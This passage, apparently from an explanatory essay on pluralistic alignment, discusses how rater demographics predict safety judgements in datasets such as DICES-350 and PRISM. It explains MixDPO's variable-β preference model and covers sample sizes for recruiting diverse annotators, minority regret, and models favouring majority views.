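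This comparison somewhat understates the effect of the group labels. A person's traits stay the same from one rating to the next, so an estimate of that person's habits already includes any effect of the traits. Without the estimates for individuals, the traits and the phase explained about 28% of the variation, part of it due to the phase, because the last phase used different and more provocative conversations. A label therefore adds almost nothing once a developer has many of a person's ratings, but it may help somewhat before then.

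A person's past judgements don't always help much in predicting their preferences either. Learning each annotator's tastes improved predictions for Community Alignment, but past judgements hardly helped in HUMAINE. Someone's choices about recipes may not help predict how they want a model to discuss religion.

Knowing a rater's demographic group can also help predict their verdict on particular subjects. For the conversation about the lynching tree, guessing "unsafe" for every Black and white rater would be right 52% of the time, while making a separate guess for each group would be right 67% of the time. The average effect across 350 conversations can be small even when the effect is large in a few of them, and those few may be the ones a developer most needs to get right.

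### Modelling strength without labels

*MixDPO* (2026) tries to serve different people better without knowing who they are. In ordinary DPO, the constant β multiplies every score gap, commonly by 0.1. A higher β means that people choose the better answer more consistently. MixDPO lets β vary from one comparison to the next and averages over its possible values:

P(A beats B) = average over β of [ 1 / (1 + e^(−β × g)) ]

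Here g is the score gap before it is multiplied by β. Training adjusts both the language model and the distribution of β. The researchers tried two distributions: the log-normal, where they estimated the average from 16 random draws, and the gamma, where the average has an exact formula.

For example, suppose β is 0.02 for half of all comparisons and 0.18 for the other half, so its average is still 0.1. If g is 40 in favour of answer A, ordinary DPO predicts that 98% of people will choose A, while MixDPO predicts 84%. Under ordinary DPO, a vote for B is therefore very unlikely and pulls the gap down strongly. Under MixDPO, the pull is only about a seventh as strong, because the vote is treated as the result of a weak preference.

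Because β is always positive, this method assumes that everyone leans towards the same answer and differs only in how strongly. It can't represent groups with opposite preferences, such as one that prefers long answers and one that prefers short ones.

The researchers trained two small models, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B, on PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment and Anthropic's HH. They treated HH as a control because it has no group labels and, they assumed, more uniform preferences. MixDPO improved overall performance by up to 11.2 points with Pythia. The gains were largest where the inferred variation in preference strength was greatest. Where preferences looked uniform, the distribution of β narrowed until the method behaved like ordinary DPO.

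One measure of how well a model serves a group is its preference margin, which is how much more probable the model makes the answer a person chose than the one they rejected. After ordinary DPO, less common education groups tended to have smaller margins in both PRISM and Community Alignment. On PRISM, MixDPO raised the average margin calculated with every group weighted equally, and left the average over all comparisons about the same.

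That is encouraging, but the test used only 425 comparisons from each dataset, so the smallest education groups can have contributed only a handful. Margins can also grow without a model predicting more choices correctly. In the example above, MixDPO needs a gap of 40 to predict an 84% majority, while ordinary DPO needs a gap of 17. This difference in scale should have raised the overall average too, so it probably doesn't explain the gains for small groups on PRISM. Still, the share of each group's choices that the model predicts correctly would be easier to interpret than the margin.

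The contrast between the datasets suggests that votes follow a single score less consistently in some than in others, but it doesn't show that a more diverse set of people is the reason. The three datasets also differ in their prompts, their candidate answers and how people recorded their choices, and a careless vote looks just like a weak preference. HH may not be especially uniform either, since Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with its crowdworkers.

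### More people or more judgements from each

Recruiting by group makes sense when the question is about the group, for instance whether a safety policy overlooks objections common among Black users. For such questions, the number of people matters most. The 3,150 overall ratings from white men in DICES-350 came from only nine people. If the share of conversations people call unsafe varies within a group with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average for nine people has a margin of error of about 13 points, however many conversations they rate. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 60 people. If each person gives only one judgement, reliably detecting a difference between 40% and 35% takes about 1,500 people per group.

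Homan and colleagues therefore advise projects with little money to recruit more people per conversation and have each person rate fewer conversations. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest first having a very broad pool rate all of a small set, to learn which traits matter for the task, and then recruiting for those traits. This is sensible as long as the first pool is big enough. If DICES-350 had been such a pilot, its nine white men would have had a large influence on which traits were chosen.

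Collecting more judgements per person is the better choice when a developer wants to adapt a model to individuals, or to tell consistent tastes from carelessness. Ali and colleagues' participants rated five answers each, enough to compare large groups but too few to learn what one person likes. A group label can supply a first guess about a new user's preferences, but asking the user directly would usually be better, since even one relevant choice can be more informative than the label.

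Xu and colleagues describe a measure, minority regret, that could help decide whether a group needs its own model. It is the difference between how well the best model for that group would serve it and how well a shared model does. If the regret is small, a separate model isn't worth building, even when the group's average ratings differ from those of other groups.

A separate model for a group is also risky, because it treats the group as having one view. In D3, people from China and its neighbours as a whole agreed with each other about as much as with outsiders (0.087 in both cases). Within that group, those over 50 agreed with each other more than twice as much as with everyone else (0.137 against 0.061), while those aged 30 to 50 agreed with each other less than with everyone else (0.033 against 0.082). The low agreement among Asian women in DICES may have a similar cause, since Homan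 and colleagues found that East Asian and South Asian women leaned in opposite directions.

Training may then exaggerate whatever majority a group has. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models to recommend one of two actions in each of 2,262 personal dilemmas. When the ten people who judged a dilemma split evenly, repeated answers from the same model still favoured one action 91% of the time on average. The study didn't divide people by group, but a model trained on one group's choices could easily behave the same way. If 60% of the group preferred one kind of advice, nearly all its members would receive it, and a model meant to represent the whole group would regularly disagree with the other 40%.
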